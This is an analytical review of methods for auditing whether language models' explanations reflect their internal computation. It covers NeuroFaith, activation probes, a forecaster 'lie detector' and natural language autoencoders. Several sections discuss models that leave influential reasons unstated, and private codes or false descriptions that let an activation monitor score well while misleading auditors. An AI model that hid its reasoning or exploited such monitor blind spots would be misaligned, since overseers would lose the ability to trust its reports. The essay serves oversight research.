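Bhan and colleagues used detection for two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. To work out "Sweden", a model first has to identify the director, Ingmar Bergman. If the model names Bergman in its explanation, NeuroFaith looks for the concept of Bergman in the activations at the last token of "Persona".

The decoder is a method called Patchscopes. It inserts an activation into an unrelated prompt containing the words "What is the following?", and a model, normally the one under audit, writes what the activation seems to refer to. Each question yields 14 readings, two from each of seven layers. The explanation counts as faithful if Bergman appears in any of them.

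The table gives percentages for 1,500 correct and 1,500 wrong answers per model. The first three columns of figures are for correct answers.

| Model | Explanation names correct step | Correct step detected | Named step detected (the score) | Correct step detected, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.0 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 47.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0 | 58.5 | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 77.8 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 46.9 |
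| Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 52.9 | 51.1 | 29.6 |

Even when the model answered correctly, the decoder found the correct intermediate step only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that the models often take a shortcut, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden. But the figures would be the same if the models always identified the director and the decoder missed him in 35% to 52% of cases, or if some of the failures were shortcuts and the rest were missed detections. The decoder might miss the director because the information is at another token, in another layer, or in a form that Patchscopes cannot translate into text.

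NeuroFaith nevertheless treats a missing detection as a fact about the model. If the answer is right and the explanation names the correct step, but the decoder doesn't find that step in the activations, NeuroFaith labels the explanation "explainer parrot". This category holds 15% to 20% of the correct answers, and some of those explanations may be accurate.

A second dataset, Socrates, gives some reason to suspect that the decoder misses intermediate steps the model did use. Its questions were chosen to make shortcuts unlikely, so if shortcuts were the main reason the decoder failed to find the step, it should find the step more often there. For Gemma-2-27B, it found the step in 36.4% of correct answers, compared with 64.9% on the first dataset. The evidence is weak because the model answered only 3.4% of the Socrates questions correctly, and those may be the ones where a shortcut still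 worked.

Detections can also be false. One model was asked for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse. It correctly answered William Chomsky but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. NeuroFaith marked the explanation as unfaithful because the readings mentioned Noam Chomsky, her actual husband, but not Halle. However, the readings came from the last token of "Carol Chomsky", and a model describing an activation for the name "Chomsky" may well write about Noam whether or not it has worked out whom Carol married. One could test this by reading the same token in a question about Carol's own father, where her husband is irrelevant.

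Bhan and colleagues also varied how many activations they read. Scores from a single activation were only about 10% below those from the full set, which they regard as evidence of robustness. Since one detection is enough, additional readings can only raise the score, and the small gap means they rarely changed the verdict. This limits how many false alarms can have accumulated across layers. But all the readings used the same token and the same decoder, so the comparison doesn't test whether that token was the right one to read.

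### Subtracting a concept

For classification, Bhan and colleagues used intervention. The models sorted news articles by subject and contract clauses by type, and their explanations cited concepts from a fixed list, such as "financial markets" or "notice periods". Each concept has a vector c, the difference of class means. The researchers subtracted a growing amount of it from the activations at the last token,

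h′ = h − λc, for λ = 0, 0.1, …, 1

and fitted a straight line to the probability of the model's answer:

probability = β₀ + β₁λ

The slope β₁ is the concept's importance, and the concept passes if its importance is above zero.

As printed, this rule has the wrong sign. Suppose an article's mention of sports events supports the answer "sport", and subtracting that concept lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6. The slope is −0.3, so the concept fails the test even though it mattered, while a concept that counted against the answer would have a positive slope and pass. The alternative formula in the same appendix, based on TCAV, correctly gives a supporting concept a positive score.

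The error is probably in the printed formula and not in the experiments. Gemma-2-9B scored 96% on correctly classified news articles. If the experiments had used the formula as printed, that score would mean that nearly every concept the model cited counted against its answers, which is hard to believe. Still, anyone who follows the printed formula will get reversed scores, and readers who rely on the published scores should check the code.

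A slope also has to pass a significance test at the 1% level. The model's probability at each λ is a fixed number, not a random sample, so the test measures how closely eleven points follow a line rather than the size of the effect. For example, a steady fall in probability from 0.900 to 0.899 would pass.

Another problem with the concept vectors is that many of the concepts occur mostly in one class of article. For Gemma-2-27B, probes for "sports events", "athletic competitions" and "jargon specific to the sport" all worked best in layer 45 and were almost equally accurate there. We would expect this if all three only detected that an article is about sport. Subtracting any of these vectors would then make "sport" less likely, even if the model had not used that particular concept.

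Bhan and colleagues report no control for this, and a random vector would not be enough. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why with an experiment that has a known cause. A sentence before each multiple-choice question claimed that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This raised the rate at which three models chose that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. None of the four models tested cited the expert in more than 6.4% of its explanations.

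Eftekharizadeh then looked for signs that the computation behind the explanation depends on which answer the expert named. In the strongest case, a direction that predicted the named answer almost perfectly also changed the model's output more than random directions with matching geometry did. But a direction fitted the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which answer the expert had named. The hospital's auditor can run the same control by fitting a second "experience" vector to shuffled labels and subtracting that.

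A fourth model passed the control on one measure, but the edits compared there differed in size. Eftekharizadeh takes a failed control to show only that use is "not established", since the model could use the information by an untested route.

### Explanations that never enter the score

In the classification tasks, NeuroFaith looks only for concepts that are present in the input. If a model's explanation cites a notice period but the contract clause doesn't mention notice, NeuroFaith never prompts Qwen about that concept. Inventing a reason therefore doesn't lower the score, even though it is among the worst faults an explanation can have.

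The researchers also kept only texts whose concepts a probe could detect in at least one layer, with an F1 above 60%. F1 combines two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it detects. The threshold is low, since a probe that labels every text positive has an F1 of 67% when half the texts contain the concept (50% precision and 100% recall).

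A restriction like this is hard to avoid, because subtracting a concept requires a vector for it. But the scores then describe only explanations whose reasons the method can test. If the hospital's model cites "bedside manner" and no probe can detect that concept, the auditor should report the reason as untested and state how many reasons went untested in total.

Bhan and colleagues call both of their results faithfulness, although detection and subtraction test different things. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the two kinds of evidence in five models. They recorded the internal features active when a model answered directly and when it answered after written reasoning, then removed the features common to both. Among cases with above-median overlap between the two sets of features, 54% also had an above-median drop in the answer's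 probability, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. An explanation may therefore do well on detection but badly on intervention.

### A probe trained on the scores

Bhan and colleagues then trained a new probe to tell explanations that NeuroFaith had marked as faithful from those marked as unfaithful. The probe's F1 ranged from 61% to 75% across models and tasks. As with the concept probes, these figures mean little without the share of positive cases.

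Even a perfect F1 would show only that the new probe predicts NeuroFaith's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If Patchscopes tends to miss obscure people, for example, the probe could do well by recognising explanations that name obscure people.

They also compared the new probe's direction with published directions for hallucination and deception, expecting it to point roughly opposite to them. For Gemma-2-27B, the cosines with hallucination were between −0.28 and −0.38. But the faithfulness direction for contract clauses had a positive cosine with deception (0.21) and a negative one with the faithfulness direction for two-step questions (−0.37). If the two faithfulness directions both measured faithfulness, they should not be opposed. The researchers reported the cosine from the most extreme layer for each pair, so these figures are all somewhat inflated in magnitude.

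Finally, they added the faithfulness direction to the activations while the Gemma models wrote explanations for two-step questions. This made between 8.7% and 11.1% of the unfaithful explanations faithful, according to the same score that had supplied the probe's labels. Subtracting the deception direction made only about 4% faithful, so the faithfulness direction probably does more than disturb the model. How it raises the score is less clear, because a model that named famous people more often would also score better if the decoder finds them more easily.

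Steering worked best, 40% to 58% of the time, in cases where the answer was right and the decoder had found the correct step, but the explanation had named something else. In most of these successes, the new explanation named the correct step, as when "Morris Halle" became "Noam Chomsky". Anyone can check that the new explanation is more factually accurate, but it can still be unfaithful.

Other explanations had named the correct step from the start, but the decoder had not found it. Between 1% and 5% of these also became "faithful". They still named the same correct step, so the new verdict must come from different decoder readings or from a difference in how the names matched.

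### A comparison with the model's answers

One experiment tests NeuroFaith against the effect of hints on a model's answers, rather than against its activations. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to the *Persona* question. If its explanation is faithful and names the wrong director, the model failed at the first step, so telling it that Bergman directed the film should help. If its explanation is faithful and names Bergman, the model failed at the second step, and the hint should help less.

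Bhan and colleagues therefore divided the first group's accuracy after the hint by the second group's. They computed this ratio separately for explanations marked faithful and unfaithful, then took the logarithm of the faithful ratio divided by the unfaithful one. For example, if the two groups' accuracies are 40% and 20% among faithful explanations, and 30% and 30% among unfaithful ones, the result is ln(2/1) = 0.69. A positive result means the "faithful" explanations were better at locating the error. Two similar tests used a hint about the second step and a changed question.

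On 352 questions, NeuroFaith did better than the other methods in six of nine combinations of test and model. In one of those six, its result was negative (−0.44), but the others were worse. With two or three methods per combination, NeuroFaith would do best in at least six by chance about 8% of the time if the combinations were independent. On the complete dataset, where it was not compared with other methods, eight of its nine results were positive. This is the best evidence in the paper that the score measures something real, because the model's answers to new questions do not depend on the decoder. But it does not provide an error rate for the decoder.

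### The circularity argument

The difficulty is not peculiar to NeuroFaith. It can be put as an argument about any audit of this kind:

1. The audit grades an explanation by its agreement with a reference measure, such as a probe, a decoder or an intervention.
2. Agreement is good evidence of faithfulness only if the reference measure usually accepts concepts the model used and usually rejects concepts it did not use.
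3. To find out whether it does, one needs cases where one already knows which concepts the model used.
4. For the explanations that need auditing, nobody has such cases.
5. Checking the reference measure against another measure does not help, because the other measure needs the same kind of validation.

It follows that agreement with the reference measure does not verify the explanation.

The argument shows that the audit's result depends on error rates that nobody has measured, not that the explanation is false or the audit useless. An auditor can try to get around premise 4 by planting causes, as Eftekharizadeh did, or premise 5 by combining measures that make different mistakes.

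### What a score of 66% can mean

Medical statisticians have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let q be the true share of cited reasons that the model used. Sensitivity (Se) is the chance that the audit accepts a reason the model used, and specificity (Sp) is the chance that it rejects one the model did not use. Then

observed score = q·Se + (1 − q)(1 − Sp)

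The first term counts correct acceptances and the second counts false alarms. Solving for q gives

q = (observed score + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose the hospital's audit accepts 66% of the model's stated reasons. The table shows what this would mean for two audits whose error rates are swapped. The last two columns apply the same formula to individual verdicts.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share q | Accepted reasons that the model used | Rejected reasons that it did not use |
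|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 60% | 82% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 93% | 99% | 18% |

The auditor would see the same 66% in both cases, even though most of the rejections are correct in the first case and four out of five are mistakes in the second.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness. For correct answers, NeuroFaith's score rose from 48% for the smallest Gemma model to 69% for the largest. The rise could reflect more faithful explanations or a more sensitive test. If the true share of faithful explanations were 70% in both models and specificity were 0.9, an increase in sensitivity from 0.64 to 0.94 would produce the same scores. Such an increase is plausible if the audited model writes the readings, because a larger model may be better at describing activations.

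Searching in many places lowers specificity. Suppose that a decoder wrongly reports a concept at only 2% of sites, and the audit accepts the concept if it appears at any of 30. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

For 14 readings, as in NeuroFaith, it would be 25%. Neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so real errors are not independent and accumulate more slowly as readings are added. An auditor can measure the overall rate by searching each question's readings for a concept from a different question. The substitute should be of the same kind, such as another film director. A decoder will rarely confuse a director with a river, so substituting a river would make the error rate look too low.

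### A probe of forecasters' confidence

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses a probe to audit a language model that forecasts news events. The model reads several articles, reasons in writing, and gives an answer with a probability. When the researchers removed one article at a time, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it usually does between runs on the same prompt.

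They then applied a probe trained to predict whether a forecast would turn out to be correct. The comparison also included 489 questions to which they had added a misleading article. The sizes of the changes in the probe's estimate and the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.57. The two moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and still did so in 78.5% of the 107 silent cases. When the researchers removed articles, the change in the reasoning text had a correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector.

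The probe and the model's stated probability both estimate the chance that the forecast is correct, so they should move together whether or not the reasoning is honest. If an auditor removes an article and the forecast changes, the auditor already has evidence that the article mattered. The probe confirms that the model's confidence changed, but it does not identify the reason or show that the model concealed it.

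The probe is more trustworthy than most as a measure of confidence, because its estimates could be checked against whether the forecast events happened. The estimates were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.3 for the model's stated probabilities. The probe was no better than the stated probabilities at ranking correct forecasts above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. Nobody has similarly tested whether it can detect missing reasons.

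Some of the silent changes may also be noise. Each stated probability was an average over only three runs, and the researchers do not report how often two sets of runs on an identical prompt differ by more than 0.05. If a forecast moved by chance, the reasoning left nothing out. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, warns against treating single runs as definitive.

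Sarfati and colleagues also found that the probe's estimate moved less in silent cases than in open ones with an equally large change in the forecast (0.065 against 0.088). They conclude that the model processes the two kinds of case differently, but chance would explain this result too, since the shift should be smaller if some of the silent changes were accidental.

The model was much more likely to disclose its use of the misleading articles. It adopted and cited the false evidence in 81% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

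### Criteria that measure different things

The argument so far assumes there is one true share q to estimate. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) question this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They analysed eight criteria for explanations that give each input an importance value or select a few important inputs. Some criteria require the values to predict how the model's score changes. Others require that removing the selected inputs lowers the score, or that removing all the other inputs keeps it high.

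They constructed an example in which three criteria each prefer a different explanation. A model has four inputs and a score of 20. Removing inputs 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign these importance values, and each selects the two inputs it ranks highest:

| Importance of inputs 1–4 | Inputs selected | Average squared error in predicting the four drops | Score with only the selected inputs | Drop after removing the selected inputs |
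|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 1 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **7** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | **19** |

The best result in each of the last three columns is in bold. The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any one input. Yet the model's score is almost zero when it has only inputs 1 and 2, because their effects depend on the other inputs. These figures contain no measurement error. The criteria disagree because they test different claims, and the statement "inputs 1 and 2 were the most important" leaves unclear which claim is meant.

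Shanklin and colleagues use credit decisions to illustrate the stakes. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method from researchers at Wells Fargo divides the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit history alone would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If the record of the applicant's credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

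They argue that the purpose of an explanation should determine which criterion applies. Free-text explanations, which their analysis does not cover, are no more precise. "I relied on her experience" could mean that the model would have rejected the nurse without her experience, that her experience alone would have been enough, or that it contributed more than anything else. The hospital's auditor has to decide which of these she is testing before she can call the explanation unfaithful.

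### Whether imperfect measures can correct one another

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, and the history of the thermometer suggests a reply to the circularity argument. Early scientists could not check a thermometer against the true temperature, because they needed a thermometer to measure it. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they made progress anyway. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with one another. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed well even when he varied their construction. This counted against mercury thermometers, even though nobody knew the true temperature. Better instruments then let scientists correct their original ones.

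The reply can also be put mathematically. Suppose that three audits each accept or reject the same stated reasons, and that their errors are independent for any given reason. There are eight possible patterns of verdicts, and their frequencies add up to 1, so the auditor observes seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are q and the sensitivity and specificity of each audit. If every audit is better than guessing, she can solve for all seven without knowing the truth about any explanation, so Premise 5 is false as a general claim.

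How much a second audit adds depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If an audit has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and there was a 50% chance that the model used the stated reason, one acceptance raises that chance to 75%. Acceptance by a second audit with the same error rates but independent errors raises it to 90%. If the second audit always repeats the first one's mistakes, the chance stays at 75%.

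Audits based on activations can easily share errors. For example, two probes for experience share errors when both track age, and several readings of one token may all repeat a famous surname. NeuroFaith's scores hardly changed when Phi-4 replaced Qwen, but both versions used the same decoder, so their agreement supports only the extraction step. In the forecasting study, a chance shift in the reasoning could move the probe's output and the stated probability together.

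The calculation with three audits would not reveal such a problem. If two probes follow age and a third measure does not, the two probes will agree more often, and the calculation will rate them as accurate and the third measure as faulty. The calculation needs all seven numbers to find the seven unknowns, which leaves none to test the assumption of independence.

The auditor should therefore combine measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way. She could compare a probe's result with the effect of editing the résumé, or with a behavioural test like the one in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which checks whether explanations help predict a model's answers to altered questions. The measures must also test the same claim. Shanklin and colleagues point out that looking for agreement helps when measures are imperfect indicators of one quantity, but not when they define different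 quantities.

Planted causes can help calibrate an audit, much as the nearly constant temperatures at which ice melts and water boils helped calibrate thermometers. The hospital's auditor could add a sentence to some résumés, such as a recommendation from a senior doctor, and keep the cases where it reverses the model's decision. The sentence made a difference in those cases, so the share in which her audit detects its influence estimates the audit's sensitivity. To estimate specificity, she could add a sentence that never changes the model's score and count how often the audit finds that it mattered. Both estimates may overstate how well the audit handles ordinary reasons like experience, which are spread across a whole résumé and harder to isolate than one added sentence.

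## Grading written explanations by how well they reconstruct activations

In the audits so far, the hospital's auditor has to choose a concept in advance, and most also require labels. A natural language autoencoder requires neither. One language model, the verbaliser, describes an activation in ordinary text, and a second, the reconstructor, approximates the activation from that text alone. The explanation scores higher when the approximation is closer to the original.

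Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Comparing the reconstruction with the activation itself does not remove the circularity of trusting an unverified measure, because a good reconstruction shows only that the text carried information about the activation, and false text can do that too.

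### How the training works

The verbaliser starts as a copy of the audited model, and the reconstructor as a copy of that model's layers up to the one under study. For each activation h, training has four steps:

1. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h inserted where a word's embedding would normally go.
2. It writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
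3. The reconstructor reads z and outputs a vector ĥ.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both models to reduce the loss.

The loss is the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely. Researchers usually report the result as

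fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

A copy of the model without further training writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They showed Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's answer from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer. After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations, and later training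 raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to the style it learned in the warm start.

The method therefore needs no human labels, but it still relies on Claude's answers as labels. Claude saw the text but not the activations, so these answers are guesses about what a model would represent.

### What the loss does not require

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the fraction of variance explained went up.

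Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proved that no reconstruction score can guarantee true descriptions. For example, a verbaliser might write "experienced" for experienced nurses and "inexperienced" for the rest, and the reconstructor might rebuild both kinds of activation well. If the two words are then swapped in everything the verbaliser writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading, the rebuilt activations and scores stay the same but the descriptions become false. Any one-to-one rewriting of the texts can be reversed in this way without changing the scores.

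The proof is about systems that could exist. A verbaliser that starts from readable English is unlikely to swap two common words, and Denamganaï acknowledges that reconstruction and truth may be correlated among the systems that training produces.

A more likely problem is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. Suppose the auditor reads "a nurse with ten years in intensive care, whose experience settled the recommendation". The reconstructor may need only the first half. If the second half doesn't change the rebuilt activation, it doesn't affect the score, whether it is true or false. If it does change the activation, the score depends on whether it moves the vector closer to the original. Testing whether her experience settled the recommendation would require an intervention.

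### Anthropic's evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions contain information that the activation should hold, such as a user's occupation. In three Claude models, performance on five such tests improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. Accuracy on a classification test rose from 83% to 86% for Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are more useful for comparing verbalisers than for showing that a verbaliser is needed.

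The researchers also checked whether the two models were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French lowered the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on exact wording. However, a code could still use false content. For example, if the reconstructor can infer that the subject is Korean history from the name of a king who never appears in the text, it can still do so when the description is translated into French.

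In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in artificial texts whose facts were all known. In all five ordinary training runs, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbaliser's output. Where the original pair had used codes, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. An auditor can make the same replacement to look for private codes.

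Fraser-Taliente and colleagues next deleted single claims from the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld add that one would expect this ordering if the reconstructor responded to how close a claim is to the subject rather than whether it is true. All the claims were about the input text, so the test does not cover claims such as "the model is weighing her experience".

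Dingeto ran a stricter test on Anthropic's published verbaliser for Qwen2.5-7B, changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is higher, because a related control detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed effects at the same rate, the corrected figure would still be about 7.5%. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words made it far worse, so most of the score seems to come from the general subject.

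False claims about the text are common in Anthropic's own results. In the initialisation study discussed below, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser's claims were correct 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though deleting them harmed reconstruction less than deleting true ones. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and confirm what they find by other methods.

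One such method uses the reconstructor to intervene on the model. The verbaliser's description of an activation at the end of a couplet's first line suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the edited words corresponded to something the model uses. It is not evidence that the rest of the description was accurate, and that description included lines of verse that were not in the prompt.

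### Starting from false descriptions

The flat rate of false claims raises the question of how much of a description's truth comes from the warm start. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained one system in the usual way and another on descriptions that Claude had been told to make false. In describing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

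| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained from Claude's descriptions, after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two systems ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Training with the reconstruction loss made the false starter very slightly more truthful and the usual starter much less truthful.

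Two control experiments show that training removes some of what the warm start introduces. In the first, Zhang and Turner ended every one of Claude's descriptions with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser learned to repeat it, but stopped completely within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. In the second, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for instance by comparing the momentum of an unfinished list to the city's merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage.

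Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that did not help the reconstructor took up space that more useful words could have filled. Training under this limit removes padding, but the limit creates no pressure to remove a false claim that helps reconstruction. The Carthage results are therefore not evidence that training would also remove a false but informative statement about a nurse.

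In the false descriptions, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly, even when everything it said about that word was wrong. The last passage of a description is usually about this final token, and earlier work had found that removing that passage ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others has little effect. When Zhang and Turner trained a system on the last passages alone, it explained 0.67 of the variance. A correct final token and a vaguely related theme may therefore be enough for a high score. Alternatively, Claude's false claims may have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor learned to recognise.

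"Plausible" here means true of the text, as judged by another Claude model. Zhang and Turner avoid the word "true" because nobody knows what Qwen was computing. A description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe is implausible, but it could in principle report something Qwen represented. The experiment used a small model and only 20,000 documents. Even its usual starter was much less accurate about the text than Anthropic's verbaliser for Opus 4.6.

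### Whether better reconstruction brings more confabulation

The flat confabulation rate that Anthropic found does not seem to hold for every model. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They report that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90.

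Those correlations are for an index that gives equal weight to two ratios. One is the share of claims that the text contradicts or does not support, divided by its value after the warm start. The other is the number of writing defects per description, such as unfinished sentences, divided by its starting value. The share of unsupported claims rose by at most about 11 percentage points, to around 80%, so its ratio can hardly have exceeded 1.2. Writing defects rose by 0.7 to 1.0 per description, to about 1.5, so their ratio must have reached roughly 2. Most of the rise in the index therefore comes from worse writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing got worse in the Claude models. Also, any two quantities that rise during training tend to be strongly correlated.

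The remaining difference is that unsupported claims rose modestly in three open models but did not clearly change in three Claude models. Model size might explain this, but so might the judges, since Lek and colleagues also count claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Either way, there is no sign that more training on reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

Descriptions did become more informative over the same period. Lek and colleagues asked a language model questions such as "Who lent the book?", giving it only the description of an activation from "Alice lent Bob a book". They compared its answers with those it gave when the description was of an activation from "Bob lent Alice a book". The gap between the two sets of answers widened during training, so the descriptions conveyed more than the topic. But most of the widening came from the wrong description becoming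 more misleading, and less from the right one becoming more helpful.

Denamganaï found that readers could recover little detail from a verbaliser's descriptions. For about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account of each conversation and eight rivals that changed one or two facts. Other models then tried to pick out the true account. Denamganaï scored them on a scale from 0%, for evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100%, for a perfect ranking. A judge that read the verbaliser's description scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, whereas the same judge scored at least 92% with the transcript. When the rivals were accounts of other conversations, scores based on Qwen's descriptions or activations were between 58% and 74%. A reconstructor from another system could use Qwen's descriptions just as well, so private codes do not explain Qwen's poor result.

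The hospital's auditor may therefore learn from a description which résumé the model was reading, but not which facts about the nurse the activation contains.

### Information that the loss cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also show that a description can be true and useful without lowering the usual loss. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the description "horizontal" correctly rules out the last two. The reconstructor still has to output a single vector u = (u₁, u₂), which in their setup always has length 1. Its squared distance is 2 − 2u₁ from (1, 0) and 2 + 2u₁ from (−1, 0), so the average is 2 for every u. The average is also 2 without any description, so describing the activation as horizontal doesn't reduce the verbaliser's expected loss.

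This happens because the best single guess depends only on the average of the remaining possibilities, and here that average is (0, 0) with or without the description. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. The reconstructor has to remove the noise with the help of the description.

In their example, the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.55, 0.5), with noise of standard deviation 0.6 in each entry. From the noisy copy alone, (1, 0) has a probability of about 51%, and (0, 1) is almost as likely. When the description rules out the vertical directions, the probability of (1, 0) rises to about 95%. The description now reduces the error, so the verbaliser is rewarded for it. The actual reward sums the errors over many noise levels, because the noisy copy reveals the activation when there is too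 little noise and is useless when there is too much.

The table compares the two methods. "Unsupported" is the percentage of claims that the text contradicts or does not support, and "accuracy" is how often a language model could correctly classify the text from the description alone.

| Audited model | Unsupported, usual loss | Unsupported, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, usual loss | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
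| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 | 84.2 | 83.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 78.4 |

Flow-NLA makes fewer unsupported claims with about the same accuracy, but most of its claims are still unsupported. It is unclear why it helps. The example with four directions shows why the usual loss gives too little credit for some true information, but it doesn't show why that loss would encourage false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording. Denamganaï's word swap also applies to Flow-NLA, because a reconstructor that undoes the swap before reading the explanation would remove the noise exactly as before.

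### Whose knowledge the text reports

Even a true description may not come from the activation. The verbaliser is itself a language model, so it may recognise a name in the activation and fill in the rest from its own knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

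They tested Patchscopes, the decoder that NeuroFaith uses, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. Both are older kinds of verbaliser, not autoencoders. On a common benchmark with questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama averaged the same when given only the original text, without activations. With Ministral, LIT averaged 61% and the text alone 68%. Success on this benchmark is therefore not evidence of privileged information.

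To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people. When the facts matched what a person's name would suggest, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%, although the audited model had learned the shuffled facts. They then used invented names and answers for six kinds of fact, such as a person's favourite food, and varied which model had learned them.

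| Who had learned the facts | LIT accuracy | Patchscopes accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Audited model only | 0% | 0% |
| Both models | 15–33% | 18–47% |
| Verbaliser only | 12–45% | 24–50% |

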